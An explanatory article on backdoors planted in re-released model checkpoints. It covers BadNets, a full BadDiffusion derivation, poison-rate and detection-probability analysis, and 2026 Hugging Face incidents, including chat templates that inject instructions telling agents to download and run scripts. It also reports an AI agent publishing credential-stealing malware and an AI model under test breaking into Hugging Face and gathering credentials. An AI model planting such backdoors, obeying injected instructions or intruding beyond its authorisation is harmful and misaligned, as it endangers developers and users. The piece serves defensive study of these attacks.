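# Backdoors in re-released AI checkpoints: outsourced training attacks and the practice of starting from public weights

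## Checkpoints, fine-tuning and hidden triggers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a condition an attacker chose. The attacker can plant one by downloading a publicly released model, training it a little further to add the hidden behaviour, and publishing the result as an improved version. Developers who build on that version inherit the backdoor.

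*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which extra training put a backdoor into Google's published generator of human faces. The model normally generates faces from random noise, but when a picture of eyeglasses is added to the noise, it produces one particular picture of a cat. A real attacker could choose a different image. The backdoored model also scored better than Google's original on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Its FID was 7.43 and the original's was 8.43, where lower is better. A developer who got the backdoored version from a stranger and checked only its FID and a batch of its pictures could therefore build a product on it without discovering the backdoor.

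### What the developer downloads

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs on a set of examples. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights, and anyone who has it and knows the network's layout can run the model or continue training it. A warm start means training from existing weights instead of random ones, and fine-tuning is a warm start on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The public checkpoint where this training starts is called the base model. Chou and colleagues cite an ordinary example of the practice in Waifu Diffusion, a third party's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a popular public model that draws pictures from text descriptions.

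Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer weights. It freezes the original ones and trains a pair of thin matrices beside a large one, and the product of the pair is added to the large matrix as a correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People share these corrections as small separate files and merge them into full checkpoints. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that backdoors can spread the same way, through successive merges and re-uploads.

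Most of this exchange happens on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download checkpoints. The best known is Hugging Face, which held 3.27 million public model repositories when Düzgün scanned it for malicious files (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

Chou and colleagues noted at the time that most research on backdoors up to 2022 concerned classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Diffusion models and language models, by contrast, produce new material. To train a diffusion model, the developer mixes random noise into real pictures in varying amounts, and the network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture. To generate a picture, the user starts the model on pure noise. The model estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result, often hundreds of times, until a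 picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture. The same procedure can repair a damaged photograph, in which case part of the starting image comes from whoever supplied the photograph.

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. This loop produces chat replies, computer programs and the commands that an AI agent issues to a machine. Any text that enters the loop can carry a trigger, including a web page that the agent opens or a date in its instructions.

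### Trigger, payload and how to measure them

The input pattern that activates a backdoor is called the trigger, and what the model does when the trigger is present is called the payload. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) backdoored a network that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom right corner, where the ordinary images are always dark. In one version of the attack, the payload was to read each digit as the next one up, so a marked 3 became a 4. They planted the backdoor by adding marked, deliberately mislabelled copies of training images to the training set and retraining the network.

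The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears; in their attack it was above 99%. Utility is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. The backdoored network got 0.48% of unmarked digits wrong and the honestly trained one 0.50%, so a user who tested the backdoored network on unmarked digits would have had no reason to suspect it.

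Their second experiment, on American traffic signs, came out less tidy. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note and the payload was to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
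| Stop signs with sticker read as speed limit (ASR) | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

All three would probably pass if judged on the average alone. But the second row shows a drop that is not visible in the average. With the bomb sticker as trigger, the network lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, the class that the backdoor assigns to stop signs carrying the trigger. A user who broke the score down by class and had an honest network for comparison could have noticed this. The backdoor also worked on a real stop sign near the researchers' office. They stuck a yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

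ASR is less suited to image generators, because their output can be more or less close to the attacker's target. Chou and colleagues therefore report the mean squared error between the output and the target, averaged over many triggered runs. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the error for the cat was about 0.003, against 0.385 for Google's untouched model. For language models, attack success can again be given as a percentage. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoored model fine-tuned to sort news articles scored 91.55% on that task, while one made from a clean base scored 91.68%. The backdoored model also leaked its confidential instructions on about 40% of triggered inputs. That ASR is modest, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

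A trigger can be any condition that the model can compute from its input. In *MetaBackdoor*, it was the length of the input. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), it is a fixed sequence of tokens that makes a model continue an English prompt in French or German. A trigger may also consist of several fragments scattered through a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) even lists a backdoor that is activated when the user fine-tunes the model.

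Attackers do not always get exactly the trigger they wanted. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle using language models it had backdoored. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies the base of the small warm-up model as the public checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was a recital of the golden ratio. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the firm's later account that the backdoor often fired on a mere mention of pi.

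### Who controls what

In this threat model, an attacker trains and publishes a model, and a user downloads it for their own task. The attacker completely controls the training: the data and labels, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), the settings of the learning algorithm, and the choice of starting checkpoint. Gu and colleagues even allowed the attacker to set weights by hand. For years this was mostly a formality, since nobody knew which values to set in a large model. In November 2026 Microsoft demonstrated Lazarus, a technique for editing the weights directly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to implant a backdoor without retraining. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

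The attacker's control is limited. The network must keep the layout that the user expects, so the attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to fit it into the existing weights. The attacker also lacks the user's private test data and cannot control any training that the user does afterwards. Finally, the trigger must reach the model once it is in use. This is easy if the model reads public web pages and hard if it runs on a closed internal archive, unless the trigger is something like a date, which occurs without the attacker's involvement.

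The user has the weights, a description of the model and its performance, and perhaps some test data, but not the altered training examples or a reliable record of the training run. A backdoor can be hard to find even with the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that contestants in the Jane Street puzzle received the complete weights of the three large models, each a backdoored DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and knew that each contained a backdoor. For two of the three models, no one fully identified the backdoor.

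*BadNets* gives the attacker's success an exact form. Let *D* be the user's test set and *a* the lowest accuracy that the user will accept. Let *P(x)* equal 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker needs weights that satisfy two conditions at once:

1. The accuracy of the backdoored model on *D* is at least *a*.
2. For every *x* with *P(x)* = 1, the model's output is *l(x)*, a label that the attacker picks and that differs from the output of an honestly trained model.

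Chou and colleagues apply both conditions to image generators. The user accepts the model if its FID or a similar score roughly matches or beats what the publisher advertised, and the attacker is satisfied if the error between the triggered output and the target image falls below a chosen threshold. Real attacks meet the second condition only approximately, so papers report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of simply whether the attack succeeded.

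Success for the user is harder to define, and neither paper does so. A reasonable definition is that the user either rejects the backdoored checkpoint or ends up with a model on which the trigger has no effect, while keeping the model useful for its intended purpose and not rejecting many checkpoints that have no backdoor. Ordinary testing does little to help because *D* consists of ordinary inputs. *P(x)* is 0 for nearly all of them, and the attacker has every reason to make the model perform as well as possible on those inputs.

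### Where the name comes from

Gu and colleagues coined the term "outsourced training attack" for cases where a user sends a network layout to a hired trainer, such as a cloud service, and gets trained weights back. When the user instead downloads a finished model from a public repository and retrains it for a new task, they called it a "transfer learning attack". Chou and colleagues brought the idea to diffusion models in December 2022 and applied the first term to a user who downloads a public checkpoint, arguing that such a user has in effect outsourced the training to whoever published it. Under their usage, which suits present practice better, an outsourced training attack is one in which the party that trained the downloaded model has planted a backdoor in it, whether or not anyone hired that party.

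*BadNets* is the usual starting point for this literature, though it was not the first work of its kind. *You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel, in 2013, with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network's weights. *BadNets* added an observation about the supply chain, that people were already accepting weights from strangers and checking little besides accuracy.

### Poisoned data and malicious files

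An outsider can also plant a backdoor without training a model, by leaving altered examples in a web page or code repository where an honest developer is likely to collect them and train on them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as threats that can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Poisoning a dataset constrains the attacker quite differently from poisoning a checkpoint, because an outsider controls only a small share of the training data. Research on data poisoning therefore puts much effort into finding how small that share can be. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a company blog post from AISLE and so a second-hand source, cites an experiment in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 backdoored a code model.

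Someone who re-releases a checkpoint does not need to keep the poison rate low, because nobody outside can inspect the training data. Chou and colleagues poisoned half of the training data for their face generator, and its FID of 7.51 was still better than that of Google's original. A low poison rate in a paper on outsourced training is therefore weak evidence of danger. Defenders also have different options in the two cases. A developer with poisoned data can search it, while a user with a backdoored checkpoint can usually compare it with the clean original if the attacker started from a public base model.

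Malicious program code in a model file is a more familiar danger. Microsoft explained in a February 2026 post on backdoor detection that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Pickle, an older file format for checkpoints, can contain instructions that the computer executes as soon as someone loads the file. Some models also come with program files that the user must run to load the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes how such code can capture secrets from the user's private training data. Attacks through files do occur in practice. Düzgün found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, most notably in a campaign that hid a Windows remote-access trojan at the end of the model files.

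Conventional security tools are useful here. Scanners look for suspicious instructions, and the newer safetensors format removes the risk that loading the weights will execute code. Neither addresses malicious behaviour in the weights themselves, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, notes this limit for safetensors. Microsoft's February post presents a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from some backdoored language models, so *Model-as-a-Trojan* goes too far in maintaining that no scanner could detect such behaviour. Its reasoning, that a conditional rule in the weights looks like any other ability until the trigger arrives, does hold for scanners that look only for code. In one Lazarus example, the payload was itself a command, and a change of date could lead the agent to download and run the attacker's program with whatever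 permissions the agent already had. A malware scan of that checkpoint would find nothing, because the malicious part consists of ordinary-looking numbers among billions of others.

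## Why developers start from public checkpoints, and what they check

### The price of a warm start

Few organisations can afford to train a capable model from random weights. Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that their smallest language model, with 7 billion weights, took 82,432 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. Weeks later, Taori and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned that model to follow instructions (*Alpaca*, 2023). The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100, plus under $500 to generate the training examples. It used about 0.03% as many chip-hours as the original training.

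The gap is also wide for much larger models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that pretraining, the long first run on general text, cost $5.3 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The later training that turned the model into a chat assistant cost $10,000 on the same basis. Neither figure includes experiments before the final run. Among image generators, the first Stable Diffusion took 150,000 A100-hours to train, according to its published description. Ruiz and colleagues, in *DreamBooth* (2022), needed about five minutes on one A100 to teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a handful of photographs. Computing has become cheaper since then, but a developer who can fine-tune still has little reason to pretrain.

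Starting from a public checkpoint saves an attacker just as much money as it saves a developer. The base model already has the ordinary abilities, so the attacker pays only for the fine-tuning that adds the backdoor and for whatever improvement the upload advertises. A few hundred dollars can be enough to publish a backdoored model that writes fluent prose. Without public checkpoints, the same attack would cost millions of dollars, and most organisations that can spend that much would be risking their reputation.

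### Families of models

People fine-tune many models because it is so cheap. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 1.5 million. By July 2026 it was 2.9 million, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, and Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on 26 November. Most models have hardly any users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the hub accounted for 97.6% of downloads.

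Many of these models descend from one another. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees from the parents that uploaders had declared. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children. Five are fine-tunes, and thirteen are quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own.

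Whom a backdoored checkpoint reaches depends partly on its place in such a tree. A popular fine-tune passes its weights on to developers who train it further, and then to their users. A quantized copy usually has no descendants and goes straight to people who run it. Most quantized language models circulate as GGUF files, a format for running models on personal computers. Düzgün's scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7% of the total (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Bin Adil and Aamir mention a 4.4-gigabyte GGUF copy of the language model Mistral-7B; a model with that many parameters normally takes up about 15 gigabytes.

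Developers can merge two or more fine-tunes, usually of the same base model, by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. This needs no training, but a developer who downloads a merge is trusting everyone who trained one of the models in it. Bin Adil and Aamir call merges common, while Laufer and colleagues found them much rarer than fine-tunes or quantized copies. Both can be right, since merging is popular in one part of the hub. Horwitz and colleagues found it about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. They also found that the descendants of merged language models drew 30% more downloads, on average, than those of their unmerged siblings.

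People now often download models from intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other people's models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second with 9.6%.

### How many models name their parent

Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face specify a parent model, and that over 60% have no documentation of any kind. Bin Adil and Aamir mistakenly cite them as saying that over 60% document no parent, when the figure is over 70%.

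Even as a measure of missing documentation, 60% looks too high. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a model card, the uploader's description of the model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier analysis of over 800,000 models, suggests where the 60% figure comes from. It found that 36% of models had no card, and about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. The researchers also read 500 cards by hand and estimated that about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total, named their direct parent. Other cards often named only the original model at the top of the family tree.

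Whether a model declares a parent is weak evidence of its uploader's honesty. The parent field is optional, many hobbyists leave it empty, and a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare. Hugging Face does not verify the field, although tools such as Bin Adil and Aamir's can now infer a parent from the weights. Other entries also seem to get little checking. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, often to terms looser than the parent's.

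Documentation also gets thinner with each generation. On average, a derivative model's card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A defender could in principle find the poisoned examples in the training data, but developers disclose it less often than they used to. By Longpre and colleagues' count, models with disclosed data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

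### The usual acceptance test

With so little reliable history, developers usually judge a checkpoint by the uploader's name, its downloads and likes, the benchmark scores on its card, and a few trial prompts or pictures. More careful developers rerun the benchmarks or compute an image-quality score such as FID. These checks weed out broken, badly trained or falsely advertised models, which are what most developers worry about.

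Download counts measure attention poorly, partly because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. For example, the test suite of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, regularly downloads Meta's small OPT-125M. To estimate real use, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and, for many of their results, ignored downloads of any model more than a year old. Attackers may also inflate the numbers. Claw Times relays findings by the security firm HiddenLayer about a fake OpenAI repository whose 244,000 downloads may have been artificially inflated. The vast majority of the 667 accounts that had liked it appeared to be auto-generated.

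A publisher's name helps if the developer reads it carefully and the publisher's account is secure. It helps much less with derivatives that no established publisher offers, such as "uncensored" models, which have had their safety training removed. Developers who want one generally have to get it from a publisher they don't know. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on the hub in July.

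Trial prompts and benchmarks test the model itself, but they miss a backdoor when none of the prompts contains its trigger. If each prompt contains the trigger with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *n* prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Share of prompts with the trigger (*q*) | 1,000 prompts all miss it | 10,000 prompts all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0% |
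| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The tester needs about 3/*q* prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, which is feasible if the trigger is a common word. It is not feasible if the trigger is a sequence of three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, such sequences, and a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain only about a billion. If the prompts were random text too, the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about 1 in 125,000, and a 95% chance would take about 375 billion prompts. Real text repeats common sequences, so a trigger that avoids them is even less likely to turn up. Random inputs are also unlikely to trigger the backdoor in the face generator described earlier, because random noise practically never forms a pair of eyeglasses.

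The table also overstates the tester's chance of finding a backdoor, because it counts every prompt that hits the trigger as a detection. The payload also has to appear, which happens with probability *s* (the attack success rate), and the tester has to notice it, which happens with probability *v*. The chance of finding nothing is then (1 − *qsv*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 in 1,000, *s* at 40% and *v* at 50%, a tester who runs 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of finding nothing, instead of 37%.

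A tester who looks only at the overall benchmark score will see almost no sign of a backdoor. Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 14,000 questions. Random variation in which questions were selected gives that score a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If 50 of the questions happened to contain the trigger and the model got all 50 wrong, its score would fall by about 0.25 percentage points. Comparing each answer with the base model's would be more sensitive, but fine-tuning without a backdoor also changes many answers.

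If a tester runs 3,000 prompts and sees no payload, they can be 95% confident that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind, assuming the trigger always produces a payload the tester would notice. This is useful for accidental faults, which users will meet about as often as testers do, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can send the trigger at any time.

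In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin of the French company Mithril Security tried this on a real hub. For *PoisonGPT* they took GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights with a published method for changing single facts, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The model still answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The model had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing would have seen the false answer. But a developer who relied on the name and the benchmark would have accepted it, and a well-chosen trigger would have been harder to find by chance.

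### What has turned up on the hubs

Attackers used Hugging Face repeatedly in 2026. In each attack below, the malicious part was in program code, a template or unused space in the file. None of these attacks is known to have involved altered weights.

In a campaign that began in September, an attacker published counterfeit versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 such repositories under seven accounts, with over 32,000 downloads in total. Instead of a model, the most popular one, with 28,412 downloads, contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, which lets code supplied with a model run. *An Empirical Study on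 Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of loading as a critical security concern across several hubs. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag the script. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and warned that not every download means an infected server.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a 24 November report by the security firm JFrog on a similar attack, run by an AI agent. The agent published a supposed fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2 that contained no weights, only a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent its keys to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a supposed Mistral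 model, also without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no real victim.

Refusing to run a stranger's code is sound advice, but the refusal did not always work in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for diffusion models. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports flaws that let a specially made repository run code on loading even though the user had not allowed it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May.

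The five repositories in Düzgün's scan for the Malspark project are closer to backdoors, because they did use triggers. A language model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that puts the conversation into the form the model expects. It can also insert text that the user never sees. In three of the repositories, all from one account, a phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction telling any agent with access to a command line to download and run a script. The phrase was "What is", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). With such a common trigger, *q* in the formula above is high, and almost any test will hit it. But if a developer tests the model in a chat window, where it has no command line, the payload can't do anything, so *v* is close to zero.

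The other two repositories, from a second account, accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Their model files carried the Windows trojan at the end, in a section that the software for running models never reads. The account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November. On the 26th it rewrote their templates to make the models begin their answers with a command that unpacked the trojan, so a developer who inspected the templates on the 25th would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one model still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. The copy had the same checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, as the malicious file.

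Düzgün's tool can repair such files by rebuilding them with a clean template and without the extra bytes, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not remove a backdoor in them.

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 could have been more serious than any of these uploads, because an attacker who can write to the hub's storage could alter a checkpoint under its real publisher's name. CBS News reported in *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) that the intruder was an AI model OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face explained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. At the time, the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models but was still assessing the damage to customers' data. Elastic, a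 security company, cites the later finding that the only customer content accessed was solutions to security exercises, in five datasets.

There is no evidence that anyone altered weights in the July breach. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the findings are limited. For instance, Hugging Face found no database writes from the nodes it examined, but this does not prove that the intruder never had write access. Still, the company reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, so its finding deserves some confidence.

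### What the lack of cases shows

There are reasons to worry less about backdoored re-releases. The attackers in these incidents had easier options than training a backdoor into a model. A malicious script works as soon as somebody loads it and can earn the attacker money the same day. A backdoor in the weights helps the attacker only if the victim deploys the model somewhere useful and the trigger then reaches it. Downloads are also concentrated on a small number of models. Longpre and colleagues found that the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 models in all, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Many of these models come from companies such as Google and Meta, and a developer who downloads one from its original publisher avoids most of the risk from strangers' re-releases.

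This reassurance is weaker for newer models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, users with no declared affiliation accounted for 33.8% of downloads and international or online groups for another 23.8%. More than half of these downloads therefore came from publishers other than companies or institutions with a known home country, though some of these publishers are well known and careful. Weights may also become more attractive to attackers as attacks through code get harder. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, block the malicious pickle files that the JFrog case relied on in part. The template attack on coding agents suggests that some attackers already want what a backdoor in the weights would give them.

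The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring if anyone was unlikely to find one. Suppose that hubs hold *N* checkpoints with backdoors in their weights, and that existing checks expose each one with probability *d*. The chance that nobody has found any is (1 − *d*)^*N*, the same formula as for the test prompts. If *d* were 1%, a hundred backdoored checkpoints would have a 37% chance of all going unnoticed, and it would take about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. If *d* were 0.1%, it would take about 3,000, which is less than one in a thousand of the repositories on Hugging Face.

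Nobody knows *d*, but it is probably small. Düzgün's scan covered the whole hub, but it looked for poisoned templates and hidden bytes, so it would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights, as would scanners for malicious code. Victims are also less likely to report such a backdoor. A cryptocurrency miner uses the processor and a trojan connects to a server, but a wrong answer or flawed code looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. An ordinary upload on a hub also gets much less scrutiny than the models in the Jane Street puzzle, where contestants knew the models were backdoored and still nobody fully identified the backdoors in two of the three large ones.

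## How fine-tuning plants a backdoor in a diffusion checkpoint

BadDiffusion, a method from Chou and colleagues, plants the backdoor that makes a model generate a cat when the input noise contains a pair of eyeglasses. It changes the training images and the training targets but leaves the network architecture and the image-generation code alone, so the victim's own unmodified software produces the payload.

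### Ordinary training

A diffusion model treats a picture as a list of colour values, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Let x₀ be a training picture. Training picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000 and mixes the picture with noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. For each step t, the model's designer fixes βₜ, the small variance of the noise that the step adds. In a common schedule, β rises evenly from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000. Then αₜ = 1 − βₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to step t. As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the mixture goes from almost pure picture to almost pure noise.

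The network receives xₜ and t and returns ε̂, an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate:

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Generation runs the other way, from step 1,000 down to step 1. At each step the sampler, the program that runs the model, computes a slightly cleaner picture:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + a little fresh noise

### The altered process

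BadDiffusion keeps this procedure for the clean training examples and uses a different mixture for the poisoned ones. Let y be the target picture, such as the cat, and let r be a training picture with the trigger pasted over part of it. The poisoned mixture is

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

With the schedule above, the weights come out as follows. The last column anticipates the result of the derivation below.

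| Step t | Weight of target y | Weight of r | Weight of noise ε | Multiple of r that the network must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Generation goes through these rows from top to bottom, starting from noise that contains the trigger and ending at the cat. Along the way, r fades out as y fades in.

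The new loss follows from subtracting r on both sides:

x′ₜ − r = √ᾱₜ · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

This is the ordinary mixture again, with y − r in place of x₀. The ordinary sampling step is therefore right for x′ₜ − r, provided that the network returns ε. Writing out that step and adding r back gives

x′ₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [x′ₜ − (1 − √αₜ) · r − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε] + a little fresh noise

The victim's sampler has no term for r. All it does is multiply the network's output by (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) and subtract the product. The missing term has to come from the network's output, which must be ε + kₜ · r, where

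kₜ = (1 − √αₜ) · √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 − αₜ)

At step 1 this is 0.00005 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 0.005. At step 1,000 it is about 0.01005 × 1 / 0.02, or 0.50. For most of the process kₜ is close to half the weight of the noise, because (1 − √αₜ)/(1 − αₜ) equals 1/(1 + √αₜ), which is always about a half. The loss on a poisoned example is then

‖ε + kₜ · r − ε̂(x′ₜ, t)‖²

(A later line in the paper gives r a weight of √(1 − ᾱₜ) in the mixture, which does not match the process that Chou and colleagues define. The derivation here uses their definition.)

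A backdoored network thus gives a slightly wrong noise estimate whenever the trigger is present, and the error moves the picture a little closer to the cat at every step. Each poisoned example has a different photograph around the trigger, so the trigger is the only part of r that they all share. This is presumably why the attacker can later add the trigger alone to the noise.

Clean and poisoned examples interfere little with each other because they are easy to tell apart, even at step 1,000. In the experiments on small photographs, the trigger was a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 colour values. The average of 588 values of pure noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A trigger that raised every value by 0.25 would move that average by six standard deviations, a shift that random noise produces less than once in a billion draws. Small triggers are harder to learn. Chou and colleagues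 used a grey square as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target, and measured how closely the output matched the hat by structural similarity (SSIM), on which 1 means identical. The output scored 0.94 with a square 18 pixels wide, 0.31 with one of 14 pixels and 0.03 with one of 4 pixels, apparently at a poison rate of 5%.

### What the warm start contributes

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide with 50,000 training examples. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Google's published CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights for 400 epochs. These are the results of fine-tuning with the grey square and the hat:

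| Poison rate | FID without the trigger | Mean squared error to the hat | SSIM to the hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Google's original) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is sufficient in most of their CIFAR-10 settings, which is generous. Over the ten pairs of trigger and target, SSIM ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 at 5%, and it exceeded 0.9 for all of them only at 10%. The averages at 5% would fit a model that draws the hat in roughly a third of triggered runs and something else in the rest. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face images 256 pixels wide, fine-tuning took 100 epochs, and Chou and colleagues say a poison rate of 20% is enough. It was enough for the eyeglasses and the cat, but with the grey square and the hat,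 the error was still 0.066 at 20% and fell to 0.001 only at 30%.

At low poison rates, training from random weights implanted the backdoor more thoroughly than fine-tuning did. At 5%, the error for the hat was 0.000003 for the model trained from random weights and 0.158 for the fine-tuned model. Part of the reason must be that the first model was trained on more poisoned examples, a million over 400 epochs compared with 125,000 over 50. An attacker who fine-tunes can make up the difference by raising the poison rate.

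In return, fine-tuning gives the attacker a model that makes much better images, because the base model can already generate them. At 20% poison, the fine-tuned model had an FID of 8.89, while the one trained from random weights had one of 19.53 after eight times as many epochs. Very short fine-tuning does reduce quality. After 10 epochs at 20% poison, a rough version of the hat appeared, but the FID was 18.10, worse than that of Google's original model. By epoch 50, it had improved to 9.14.

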